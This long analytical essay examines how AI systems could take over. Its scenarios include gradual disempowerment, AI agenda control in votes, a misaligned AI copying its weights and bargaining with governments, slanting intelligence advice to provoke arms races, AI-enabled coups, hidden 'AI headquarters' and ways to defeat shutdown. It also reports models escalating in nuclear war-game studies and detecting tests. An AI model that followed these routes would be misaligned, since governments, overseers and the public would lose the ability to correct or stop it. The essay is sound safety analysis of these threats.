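Culture has also depended on people. A belief or custom could spread only if people adopted it, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. AIs can create stories, news and arguments and pass them to other AIs, so an idea could spread even if it only harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence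 within the states around them.

A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them content. States funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which restrains even a dictator, and automated forces would remove that restraint. If AIs drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might eventually need an AI to understand those laws.

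Using one of these systems to repair another could leave people with less influence. If people lost their wages, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, and would have little to bargain with if it ignored them. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and grow further under the resulting laws. A government that tried to protect culture by controlling what AIs say would gain more power over what its citizens hear.

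One objection is that the argument assumes present-day society is better than it is. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If it is not, part of the decline came before AI. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that societies satisfy people's preferences fairly well, and they note that even brutal governments have needed human labour and obedience. AI could end that dependence in a bad society as well as in a good one.

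Another objection is that loyal AIs could warn their users of the danger and help people organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But a loyal AI does what its user wants, and a business owner worried about competitors will probably ask it to cut costs before asking how humanity can keep its influence.

Gradual disempowerment would also make a takeover much easier for any misaligned AI, because there would be fewer soldiers who could refuse its orders and fewer workers who knew how to manage without it.

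### Three ways AI can change who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure people's influence, so that researchers can tell whether it is shrinking. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whenever they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive.

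Suppose a council of five people decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change this.

- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. If the council automates the work of two members and shrinks to three people, any two of them can decide, and there are only three such pairs.
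- AI enfranchisement means that AIs join the group that decides. If AIs replace two of the five members, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is entirely human. The two AIs can win any vote with the support of one person. If they were joined by a third AI in place of another member, the AIs could decide everything alone.
- AI agenda control means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. The AI does not need a vote.

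A council member who always votes the way an AI recommends has in practice given the AI a vote, which few organisations would do openly.

Agenda control is harder to notice, and a small example shows how powerful it can be. Three council members have money for one project, and they rank the possibilities differently:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Road |
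| Ben | School | Road | Hospital |
| Chloe | Road | Hospital | School |

An AI prepares the options for a council choosing among a road, a hospital and a school. If the AI leaves out the road, the hospital beats the school with Ana's and Chloe's votes, even though Ben and Chloe both prefer the road to the hospital.

Even if the AI had to present all three projects, it could get its way by choosing the order. Suppose the council first votes on two projects and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with the hospital and the school, the hospital wins and then loses to the road. If it starts with the school and the road, the school wins and then loses to the hospital. If it starts with the road and the hospital, the road wins and then loses to the school. An AI that knew the members' preferences could therefore get any of the three results without lying. Members who saw what was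 happening could vote tactically, but in this example the AI could anticipate that and still get the result it wanted by choosing a different order.

Economists have studied the same problem among people. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a group of voters and an agenda setter who has no vote. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and the agenda setter can choose proposals as the voting proceeds. If the voters' preferences fit a certain pattern, the agenda setter has "dictatorial power".

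The order of votes matters in the example because the preferences form a circle, with each project losing to one of the others. If Ana and Ben both put the hospital first, it would win whatever the order. The AI could still stop it from winning by leaving it off the list, but councillors who had campaigned for a hospital would ask why it was missing.

An AI has more control when people don't know what the options are. A manager who asks it to pick five candidates from 4,000 applications will probably never hear of the other 3,995. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people can't notice the absence of an option they never knew about.

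In the model, the loss of influence is complete when a single minimal coalition can decide everything. That coalition could consist of AIs or of one human dictator. Moon and Boudreaux therefore propose tracking who belongs to the decisive coalitions as well as how many there are and how small they can be.

### What measures of delegation show

The amount of work AI does is easier to measure than its authority. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This work matters for takeover because an AI that helps build its successors might influence their goals, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027.

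But Anthropic published the figure about itself and used its own models to rate the work. People also supervised the projects that Claude led. Readers can't tell from the figure who chose the projects, who could cancel them, or whether the supervisors checked every result or approved everything without reading it.

Military contracts are even less informative about authority. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An army could spend that money on software that summarises reports or on software that selects targets. How much authority it delegates depends on what the software can do without approval and how long an officer has to stop it.

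People can also keep their formal authority and still do whatever an AI suggests. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and others looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher on personal subjects such as relationships. That is reassuring about a typical chat, but a rare problem can affect many people when millions use a system. The study covered consumers, so it gives little idea of how often officials or managers defer to AI at work.

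Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The trend matters more than any single reading. Overrides may fall because people have stopped checking or because the AI has improved. An organisation could find out which by slipping in some recommendations it knows are bad and counting how many its staff reject.

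Such a test would help interpret cases like the shop in San Francisco, where people reviewed the AI manager's recommendation to dismiss an employee and then carried it out. People formally made that decision, but how much authority the AI had depends on whether they would ever have refused. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make and how much money they spend without supervision.

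### Would organisations keep control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to delegate slowly and stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. An AI may do well on a test long before a hospital can change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI. Companies also have a reason to keep AI under control, because mistakes cost them money.

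The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure is consistent with this, because an AI company's staff understand the technology and can start using a new model the day it is ready. A bank or a court would take longer. But a misaligned AI could do the most with its authority at an AI company, so slow adoption elsewhere would be only partial protection.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that competition discourages caution. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI decide faster. People will also have less reason to learn skills that they expect AI to take over, so companies will find fewer people who could do the work instead of AI.

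Whether human review saves a company money depends partly on how often its AI makes mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a person can review each one for $20. The AI gets 2% of them wrong, each mistake costs $5,000, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Reviewing every decision costs $20,000 a day and prevents $50,000 in losses. If a better model gets only 0.2% wrong, the same reviews still cost $20,000 but prevent only $5,000 in losses. A competitor that stopped reviewing decisions would then have lower costs.

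These numbers are invented to illustrate how good behaviour could lead even a careful company to stop checking its AI. The calculation includes ordinary mistakes, which the company can observe and estimate the cost of, but leaves out the chance that the AI is misaligned and waiting to act, because such an AI would make no unusual mistakes until then.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger where a single mistake could kill many people, or where the law requires a person to take part. For example, an airline can't gain an advantage by flying without pilots if no airline is allowed to. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues also support limits on AI's authority, but they expect companies to try harder to get around limits that cost them more money. Countries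 that adopt such limits might also fall behind rivals that do not.

Slow adoption would give people more time to notice problems, but would not guarantee that they could reverse it. An organisation that spends twenty years rebuilding itself around AI may be careful at every stage and still end up unable to work without it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an extreme case in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. Those people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from changing course.

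Human approval would also mean little if an AI wrote all the options, unless the person had enough time and knowledge to reject the whole list and suggest something better. A company trying to cut costs would find it hard to justify paying for that time, especially if the AI's suggestions had been good for years.

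## Could an AI profit from conflict among people?

A government that fears a rival may give an AI things it would refuse in calmer times, such as weapons, factories or freedom from the usual limits. An AI could take advantage of this in four ways. It could offer one side technology in return for protection. It could benefit when rivals loosen their limits on AI to keep up with each other. It could provoke or prolong a conflict. Or it could help a small group seize power, and then hold power through them.

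An AI could honestly trade technology for a government's protection if the government knows that it is dealing with an AI and what the AI wants. Provoking a conflict nearly always requires deception. To benefit from an arms race or a coup, a misaligned AI usually has to hide its goals, but it may not need to lie about anything else.

### Bargaining with governments

Shulman describes a bargain between a misaligned AI and a country that has fallen behind in AI. In the interview with Patel, transcribed in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the bargain goes roughly like this:

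1. The AI gains control of its servers and copies its weights elsewhere.
2. It contacts the leaders of an isolated country such as North Korea, or of a great power that is behind in AI.
3. It offers technology that would help the country catch up. In return, it asks for workers and materials to build robots or server farms that the AI will control.
4. The country quickly becomes too dangerous to attack, and the AI gains infrastructure that its developer cannot switch off.

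The AI could prove part of its offer at once by handing over a design that the country's engineers can test. Nobody could check whether it would keep its promise to treat the country well later, but it could point out that another government may accept if this one refuses.

Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman hopes he is right, but replies that an AI's promise to treat the country well would not be totally unbelievable, since the AI might give up little by keeping it. Leaders who expected a stronger neighbour to crush their country might also accept a 30% chance that the AI would betray them, although the rest of the world would share that risk and gain nothing from the deal.

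Shulman's AI also makes threats. It might release a disease and give the cure only to those who surrender, or show a leader that it can have people assassinated. Such threats would make the offer harder to refuse, but they would also show every other government how dangerous the AI was, and so cause more alarm than an offer to trade alone.

The AI in this story has already escaped by hacking, and it knows its counterparts' secrets because it has broken into their systems. An AI under its developer's control would find it harder to bargain, because it could not deliver what it promised. A human ally might copy its weights for it, or the country's own spies might steal them, in which case people would do the hacking. The AI could then bargain with its new hosts for more freedom, but asking openly for concessions would reveal that it had goals of its own, and hosts with enough expertise could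 retrain it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Shulman supports this idea with the history of the conquistadors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an earlier essay by the AI 2027 writer Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, had discussed the same history. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small Spanish forces. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

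Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to answer the claim that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. They had far less, but they had better weapons, which won them local battles, and they joined conflicts that were already under way. Kokotajlo puts local allies at 98% of Cortés's army. Shulman adds that the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too after the conquest.

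Kokotajlo warned in the essay that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion. The history still complicates the comparison in several ways.

- **Disease.** Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven the Spaniards out and before Cortés returned to besiege it. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, so it may not have been essential. But Afonso captured ports, which is a smaller achievement than conquering an empire.
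- **The allies' aims.** The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had long been enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an essay for an undergraduate history journal, explains that Spanish writers infantilised the native population to justify the conquest. Their accounts may therefore give the Spaniards too much of the credit.
- **Reinforcements.** Afonso received more support from home than the other two. Cortés gained hundreds of soldiers by defeating a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and then recruiting its men.

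The three conquests Kokotajlo describes are reasonable evidence that a small force can win by joining other people's wars. They are weaker evidence of how often this works, because he chose cases in which it did. An AI with enough computers could reinforce itself by making copies, which no conquistador could do. But unlike Cortés, an AI needs electricity, which its opponents could cut off. A government that receives an AI's offer of alliance can also read that the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés and then came under Spanish rule.

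### Rivals that loosen their limits

An AI does not have to offer anyone a deal if rival countries are already competing to give AI more power. Shulman expects such a race if the great powers distrust each other. AI could make industry and weapons improve so fast that a country without it would be helpless against one that had it. A country a year or two ahead can wait before it builds a robot army, but once others catch up, it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than building one. Even if it builds only factories, AIs will operate them, and factories full of robots can soon produce weapons.

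The incentives are easier to see with numbers. Suppose two countries each decide whether to keep strict limits on AI. If both keep them, there is a 5% chance of an AI takeover. The chance rises to 15% if one country loosens its limits and 25% if both do. A country that keeps its limits while its rival loosens them also has a 40% chance of falling under the rival's control. Each country's total chance of losing its independence, to an AI or to its rival, is then:

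| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep our limits** | 5% | 55% |
| **We loosen our limits** | 15% | 25% |

Neither country gains by loosening its limits on AI if it is sure that the other will keep its own. But a country is safer loosening its limits if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will do so. If both countries loosen their limits for this reason, the chance of an AI takeover rises from 5% to 25%, although neither wanted this.

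These figures are invented. If the risk of takeover were smaller or the prize for winning larger, a country might loosen its limits no matter what its rival did. Shulman wants the great powers to give one another credible assurances that they are not racing. In the example, those assurances would be enough to keep the limits in place, because each country only needs to be confident that the other is not racing.

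A misaligned AI could benefit from such a race without hacking its way into the factories and armies. The AIs Shulman describes have already hacked their software controls, but they use this to avoid discovery, and people build the robots for their own reasons.

### Provoking or prolonging a conflict

An AI that wanted a race could also try to start one. In the example above, a government that sees a 20% chance of its rival loosening its limits should keep its own, and one that sees a 30% chance should not. An AI that analyses intelligence for the government might be able to make up that difference in a few steps:

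1. Officials ask the AI what their rival is doing.
2. The AI stresses the alarming evidence and plays down the rest.
3. The government loosens its limits or builds more weapons.
4. The rival notices and does the same, so the AI's warnings now look correct.

The AI could prolong a conflict in the same way, by advising that a peace offer was probably a trick. None of this is hacking if officials gave the AI the evidence and asked for its opinion. Forging a message or staging an attack in the rival's name would probably require hacking, and would leave more for investigators to find. Slanted advice is safer for the AI, though an agency might notice the pattern if it compared the advice with the work of human analysts or another developer's model.

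A full-scale war could be a disaster for the AI, because it could destroy the server farms and chip factories the AI depends on. A long rivalry just short of war would suit it better. Shulman thinks this could change once the AI had compact equipment from which it could rebuild an industrial economy without people. Training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so a misaligned one might not mind losing most of its copies if a few survived along with that equipment. The threat of nuclear retaliation would then do little to restrain it.

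### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Governments already use AI for advice on strategy. Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that chatbots already shape the discussions of human strategists, though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Researchers have therefore begun to test how AI models behave in simulated crises.

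Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

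Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, also in 95%. The figure in King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to the threats. When one model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

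The games also included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, reports 46 such accidents and objects that the totals count them as the models' own behaviour. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, though one of its choices was already a large nuclear strike.

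*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions, and they chose nuclear weapons much less often than models do in long games. It collected about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries as the main actors. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

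Neither study shows that AI models want conflict. Payne told the models to act as national leaders in a crisis, gave one leader a risk-tolerant personality, and in some games warned that an opportunity might not come again. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, but a model that plays a ruthless leader may only be imitating the many books and articles about such leaders in its training data. Studies from 2024 by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues had already found that models tended to escalate, though those models were much older.

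The results are more informative about the quality of AI advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Advice that varies this much could worsen a crisis by accident. It would also make deliberate manipulation harder to detect, because officials would already be used to erratic answers.

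Deadlines also changed how GPT-5.2 played Payne's games. In open-ended games, it was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of the eight against other models. A government that tested such a model only in slow-moving crises would misjudge how it behaves in urgent ones.

Claude's behaviour is a warning to anyone who might bargain with an AI. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but when they were higher, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adapt. A government could make the same mistake by trusting an AI with an army because the AI had kept smaller promises.

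### Coups that rely on AI

People have carried out more than 200 successful coups since 1950, and every one needed soldiers who would obey illegal orders, or at least not resist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. If AIs controlled the weapons and did the work of officials, one person with the AIs' loyalty could seize a country without persuading anybody else. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could stop other forces from intervening.

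Forethought, a research organisation, describes four ways to do this with military AI, as well as coups of a more traditional kind. Most do not depend on hacking:

| Route | How it works | Does it need hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AIs obey one leader even when the orders are illegal | No |
| Secret loyalty | The head of an AI company has its AIs build hidden loyalty into the systems that the army later buys | No, unless the company's own security stands in the way |
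| Hacking | A small group breaks into many military AIs through flaws that they share | Yes |
| Secret build-up | AIs design and manufacture weapons without human workers who might talk | No |
| Traditional coup or gradual power grab | A leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution | Not necessarily, though both of Forethought's examples include cyberattacks |

Even a successful coup of this kind might not be an AI takeover. If the AIs do what the new ruler wants, a person is in charge, even if that person needs few human supporters. The coup becomes an AI takeover only if the ruler loses control of the AIs. Forethought is mainly concerned with human coups, but it thinks someone might unknowingly use misaligned AIs to stage one. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves.

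A misaligned AI could aim for this outcome. It could find an ambitious leader, offer good advice, and recommend replacing unreliable officers and officials with AIs. The leader would have a selfish reason to agree, since people can refuse orders or inform on their boss. But each replacement would remove someone who could have helped the leader switch the AI off, so there might be nobody left to help when the AI stopped obeying.

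The AI would mainly have to deceive the leader, who would then deceive everyone else. It could even be fairly open with the leader, since a ruler who would go to prison after losing power might knowingly let an AI make most of the decisions in return for protection.

A would-be dictator has good reason to test the loyalty of military AIs, and could keep some human guards or buy AIs from several developers. But the easiest way to test their loyalty may be to ask the best AI available. Forethought imagines a head of state getting this kind of technical advice. A misaligned AI adviser could recommend copies of itself.

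Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Both rules would also hinder an AI working through a human leader, because the AI would have to win over several leaders or cooperate with other developers' AIs. Training military AIs to obey the law would help less against a misaligned AI, which might obey the law only until the coup began.

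### Would rivals unite, or their AIs check each other?

Rival countries may stop competing once they see a greater threat. Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, although they distrusted it before and after. Every great power would prefer not to lose its government to an AI. As long as AI depends on a few server farms and chip suppliers, governments know where to find them.

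This is a strong objection to the plan in which an AI openly offers its services to a weak country, because the offer reveals the threat. But the AI needs only one government to accept. If each of ten governments independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refused would be only 35%. The other nine could attack the one that accepted, so the AI would have to make its new ally too dangerous to attack before the others found out.

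The objection is weaker when no AI is visibly a threat. In an arms race, each government sees its rival as the enemy and the AI as its best defence. In a coup, other countries may see only another dictator. Governments could still agree to limit AI without having caught one misbehaving, but they would have to act on a risk that some of their advisers thought was imaginary.

Rival AIs might also check each other. If the AIs of two countries want different things, each could gain by exposing the other's plans. But they might cooperate instead, like the AI reviewers in Shulman's scenario. Shulman thinks they could communicate through public web pages or scientific papers, using references that people would not recognise. Even if the AIs had to share power, each might get more of what it wanted than it would under human control.

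AIs would not automatically cooperate with each other. Shulman accepts that AIs facing early replacement might act before the others, and their attempt would warn people about the rest. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude playing opposite sides reached nuclear escalation by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns. These copies were playing characters with opposing interests, so the games are weak evidence of what they would do with a shared goal. The AIs in the vending-machine simulation also broke their agreements when cheating was profitable.

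AIs might find it easier than governments to make agreements that both sides can trust. Two AIs could perhaps design a joint successor, as in the scenario AI 2027, and inspect it for signs that it favours one side, which two human rulers cannot do with an heir.

If the AIs fought each other, people would not necessarily benefit. European empires fought one another for centuries, and some of the peoples they colonised gained time by playing them off against each other, but few kept their independence. People would be safer if at least one powerful AI was loyal to them, or if the competing AIs still needed human help to win.

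## Could people still take the power back?

An AI with money, supporters and official authority has not taken over if people can take those things away. Christiano made a similar point in the first of his Hinton Lectures, in Toronto in November 2026. He said that after a takeover, a president who wanted to stop the AIs would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

The three main ways for people to take power back from an AI are to switch off the computers it runs on, revoke the legal rights that it or its company depends on, or use force. Hacking could help an AI defeat any of these, but each can also fail without hacking.

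### Switching off the computers

As long as only the developer has an AI's weights, the developer's staff can stop every copy. Once copies run on other people's servers, somebody has to find each copy and persuade or compel the server's owner to shut it down. If an AI runs at 20 sites in different countries, and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of closing each site, they have only a 36% chance of closing all 20. A single surviving site could supply copies to new ones.

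A leading model needs racks of expensive processors and a lot of electricity, so it can't be concealed on ordinary laptops. But it can run openly in data centers owned by lawful businesses, which can go to court to keep them running. If a data center is abroad, the government there may refuse to help shut it down.

People could also leak or steal the weights without the AI's help. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano worried that there would be a good chance of this if a developer held back a very powerful model for safety reasons. The developer couldn't switch off the leaked or stolen copies.

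Even if people know where every computer is, they may be unwilling to accept what they would lose by switching them off. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototype tools for checking what AI chips are doing, gave an example in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). If the United States and China agreed to pause the training of leading models, neither could easily confirm that the other's data centres were only running existing models, so they would probably have to close the data centres entirely and lose everything else the chips do.

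Better tools would allow a narrower shutdown. Amodo's pilot repeats a cluster's work on a separate server and checks that the agreed model accounts for all of the cluster's network traffic. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this kind of verification.

Switching off an AI also gets harder as people stop doing the work themselves. Kokotajlo has proposed a slower transition to advanced AI that would keep the whole process reversible. Even under that plan, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Few people would then have recent experience of running a hospital or a power station without AI. To switch off one AI, the country would probably need another that it trusted to take over the work.

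### Revoking legal rights

A court can dissolve a company, a regulator can cancel its licence, and a ministry can withdraw an AI's authority to approve payments. These measures can cut an AI off from money, staff and new hardware, although they don't stop computers from running. They are also much less disruptive than a general shutdown, because authorities can target a single company.

A court order works only if someone carries it out. If a bank has put an AI in charge of its accounts, that AI would have to carry out any order to freeze the AI's own money. Refusing openly would alarm people, so the AI would do better to ask for clarification, appeal, or move the money while the lawyers argue. Legal procedures also usually give a company notice, and an AI could use that time to prepare.

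Political protection may keep the government from issuing the order at all. A company that pays taxes and employs people has influential friends, who could defend it without wanting an AI takeover or even believing that one is possible. A minister who proposed closing the company would have to overcome their opposition, and might have little more than suspicion as evidence.

### Using force

Police can cut the power to a building, and an army can destroy the building. Courts ultimately rely on such force too, since police will eventually enforce their orders if an owner keeps ignoring them. An AI could resist without hacking if a government had already put it in charge of drones or air defences, or if it owned a robot factory that could switch to making weapons.

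AI might not have to win a battle to keep power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky compares a well-defended AI site to the many fairly small countries that people hesitate to attack today. Human allies at the site would help deter an attack even if they never fought, because bombing it would kill some of them.

Until an AI has weapons or a protector, force is the most reliable of the three methods. It doesn't require the AI's cooperation, and it can be as simple as a few people cutting a cable. An AI therefore has good reason to avoid a confrontation until it has somewhere safe to run.

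### Karnofsky's AI headquarters

In Karnofsky's main scenario, most AIs run in a few large server farms. If people realised the AIs were hostile, they could attack those server farms and destroy most of the AI population. The AIs therefore need at least one property, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

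Allies could buy the AIs a server farm, or the AIs could hack their company's server farm and use it secretly. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs already operating military drones could defend some territory, or that a government could agree to protect them. Only secret use of the company's server farm clearly depends on hacking, although somebody would also have to copy the AIs' weights onto any servers that allies provided. Karnofsky expects AIs to combine these methods. For example, they might deceive their company for long enough to recruit allies, then threaten officials until they control some military forces.

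The AIs' headquarters would grow like a business, earning money and spending it on land, computers and factories. A huge number of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground, or they could spread over several sites. When they were ready to attack, AIs elsewhere would help them. People could shut down any AIs they caught helping, but would then struggle to get useful work from their own servers and robots, while the headquarters kept producing.

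### When would the authorities notice and act?

The authorities would almost certainly know the building existed, because a large data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and deliveries of chips. But thousands of ordinary data centres need the same things, and an electricity meter can't show which model is running or whose goals it serves. Verification tools like Amodo's might reveal an unexpected model, if the law required the site to install them. Otherwise the authorities would probably depend on someone inside to tell them.

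Noticing something suspicious might not be enough for people to take the power back. Karnofsky thinks it could be obvious that the AIs at a headquarters were seeking independence and behaving unethically, but unclear how big a threat they posed. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

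A company can react to a warning sign without stopping for long, as OpenAI did with its model Astra in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training project after finding that Astra was alarmingly good at hacking, but then released the model even though tests could not prove it safe. This warning was easier to set aside than a discovered headquarters would be, because Astra's hacking skill was not evidence that it wanted power.

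The evidence against a headquarters would probably improve over time, but closing it would also become more expensive. Suppose a government estimates that a successful takeover would do $1 trillion of harm. Early on, it sees a 0.1% chance that a certain site is hostile, and closing the site would cost $2 billion. The expected harm is only $1 billion, so the government leaves it open. A few years later, the chance looks closer to 5%, which raises the expected harm to $50 billion. But hospitals and power companies now rely on the site, and closing it would cost $100 billion, so the government still leaves it open.

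With these invented figures, closing the site never looks worthwhile, even after the government's suspicion grows fiftyfold. A government that put the harm at $10 trillion would close it in both cases. Since a takeover would be permanent and affect everyone, even $10 trillion is probably too low. But officials are used to weighing harms that fall within their own term, so they might use a figure closer to the first one.

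### Christiano on why shutdown may be hard

Christiano devoted his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, to why an AI that tried to overpower human institutions might succeed. He sees advantages for AI in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He also expects AIs to be very numerous. According to BetaKit (2026), he said that if progress since 2018 is a guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster.

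Political skill requires no hacking. A company could lawfully own the laboratories and factories needed to develop new weapons, though many governments would forbid it to make some of those weapons. An AI would have to hack other people's robots, but it could misuse the robots it already operated without hacking anything.

In remarks that Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Christiano gave several reasons to doubt that people could shut down an AI. It could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also create confusion while a government was trying to shut it down. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

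A government can cut the power to a server farm without the public understanding why, but it needs engineers, judges and officers to cooperate, and they may be just as confused as the public. The confusion would do the most damage if the government had a record of abusing its powers, because people would have good reason to suspect the emergency was an excuse.

Competition makes the decision harder still. Christiano particularly fears that the United States will not conclude that further development is unsafe until the technology has reached an adversary. American officials would then have to choose between continuing development they thought dangerous and stopping while the other country went ahead.

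They might have to make this choice quickly. Gibbs describes a scenario from Christiano in which AI goes from having moderate effects to having superhuman ability in a few months. Tests might not give clear warning, because AI systems can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Christiano thinks "our brakes are not good enough" and wants developers to slow down now, while they build the means to slow down later.

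He thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. His account of how a takeover might begin also relies on hacking. *Експерт от OpenAI*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa on the first lecture, describes an AI that takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, takes over other organisations and wins people to its side. The lectures therefore give good reasons to think people could fail to shut down an AI even if it didn't hack anything, but weaker reasons to think it would get that far without hacking.

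### Buterin's defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about people's chances in a conflict. In July 2025 he published a response to AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes many of his points and answers them. According to one commenter there, Buterin accepts the story up to its last steps for the sake of argument. He then examines three of the AI's tools, biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that its victory is "far from a slam dunk".

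His defences against disease include sensors, air filters and lamps in buildings, and a wearable device that could make and inject a treatment within moments of an infection. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely install air filters. People would also have AI running on their own devices and loyal only to them.

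Buterin prefers defences that make everyone harder to harm over a central authority that hunts for threats, because a powerful AI could turn that authority's systems into a weapon. He accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, but doubts that it would kill everyone. Survivors might still reach the server farms, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason not to attack.

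The main reply is that AIs would build these defences. In AI 2027 the best AIs are all on the same side, so they could fail to develop a defence that threatened their plan, or develop a poor version of it. Buterin's argument requires a capable AI that is loyal to people. Kokotajlo thinks there may not be one, because the first misaligned AIs could use their lead to prevent it. Without any hacking, they could arrange a merger between AI companies or sell products so good that rival companies closed.

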